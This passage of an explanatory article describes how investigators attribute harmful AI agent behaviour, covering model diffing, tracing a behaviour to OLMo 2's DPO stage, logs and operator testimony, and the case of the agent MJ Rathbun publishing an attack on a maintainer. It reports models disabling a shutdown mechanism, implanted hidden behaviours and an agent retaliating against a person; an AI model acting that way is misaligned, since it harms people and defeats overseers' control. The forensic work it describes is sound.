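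Even a clear cause doesn't reveal a motive. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For instance, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped disabling it once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. *Model Incrimination* also warns that a harmful action may come from confusion. It proposes that investigators first generate several possible explanations, and offers six test environments for practice.

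Comparing versions of a model can show whether training introduced a behaviour, and when. If the previous version does the same thing in the same context, the latest round of training isn't the cause. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found a harmful behaviour that emerged in OLMo 2 during direct preference optimisation (DPO). It could trace the behaviour to that stage because the model's developers had published the versions from before and after it. Goodfire then ranked the comparisons in the preference data by how likely each was to have caused the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected responses, and repeated the training.

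*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two ways to find a behaviour nobody has noticed. One subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the main direction of change, which should contain whatever the training implanted. The other amplifies the differences between the two models' next-token predictions, so a faint tendency becomes visible in the text.

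Most outsiders can't make these comparisons. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one illustrative case from three positions. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The company using the model can check its prompts, documents and logs, and reach a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator without access to the model can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the model or its input causes it. Journalists and Moltbook's readers are usually in the regulator's position or a worse one.

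Logs and timing can show whether a person was directly involved. OpenClaw keeps records of scheduled tasks, so investigators can identify actions that didn't follow a message from the user. If an action appears in the system's logs but not in the session transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Timing alone is weaker evidence. MJ Rathbun published its attack 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. It is very unlikely that one person typed everything in that period, but The Shamblog acknowledges that the operator could have begun the session with an order to retaliate. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but he gave the result little weight because the agent was often replying to people, so the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake.

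Logs may also be scattered across companies. According to The Decoder, MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies so that none of them would see everything the agent did. Investigators would have to combine the companies' records, and a rerun would need the model that was active at the time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the message history and a copy of the agent's files after an incident. These may not be enough to recreate the incident if the agent was using live websites, whose responses will have changed. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't get identical behaviour from OpenClaw even when they kept everything under their control the same. When they asked it to set a reminder, it sometimes scheduled a task and sometimes edited its heartbeat file.

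Finally, investigators can ask the operator, who may be the only person who knows what instructions the agent received. *HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a system for recording evidence about agents, notes that no identity standard in use traces an agent's authorisation back to a person. Investigators may therefore be unable to find the operator unless the operator comes forward. The operator's answer may be self-serving, but investigators can check it against the logs, and an admission against the operator's interests is stronger evidence than a denial.

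Asking an agent to explain its own behaviour is less useful. *HANSARD* treats the answer as something to explain, not as testimony. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of its accounts, which only someone with access to the accounts could do. The operator's statement later appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of the same kind of access. It doesn't prove that the statement was true, or that the published SOUL.md was the file the agent was using when it attacked Shambaugh.
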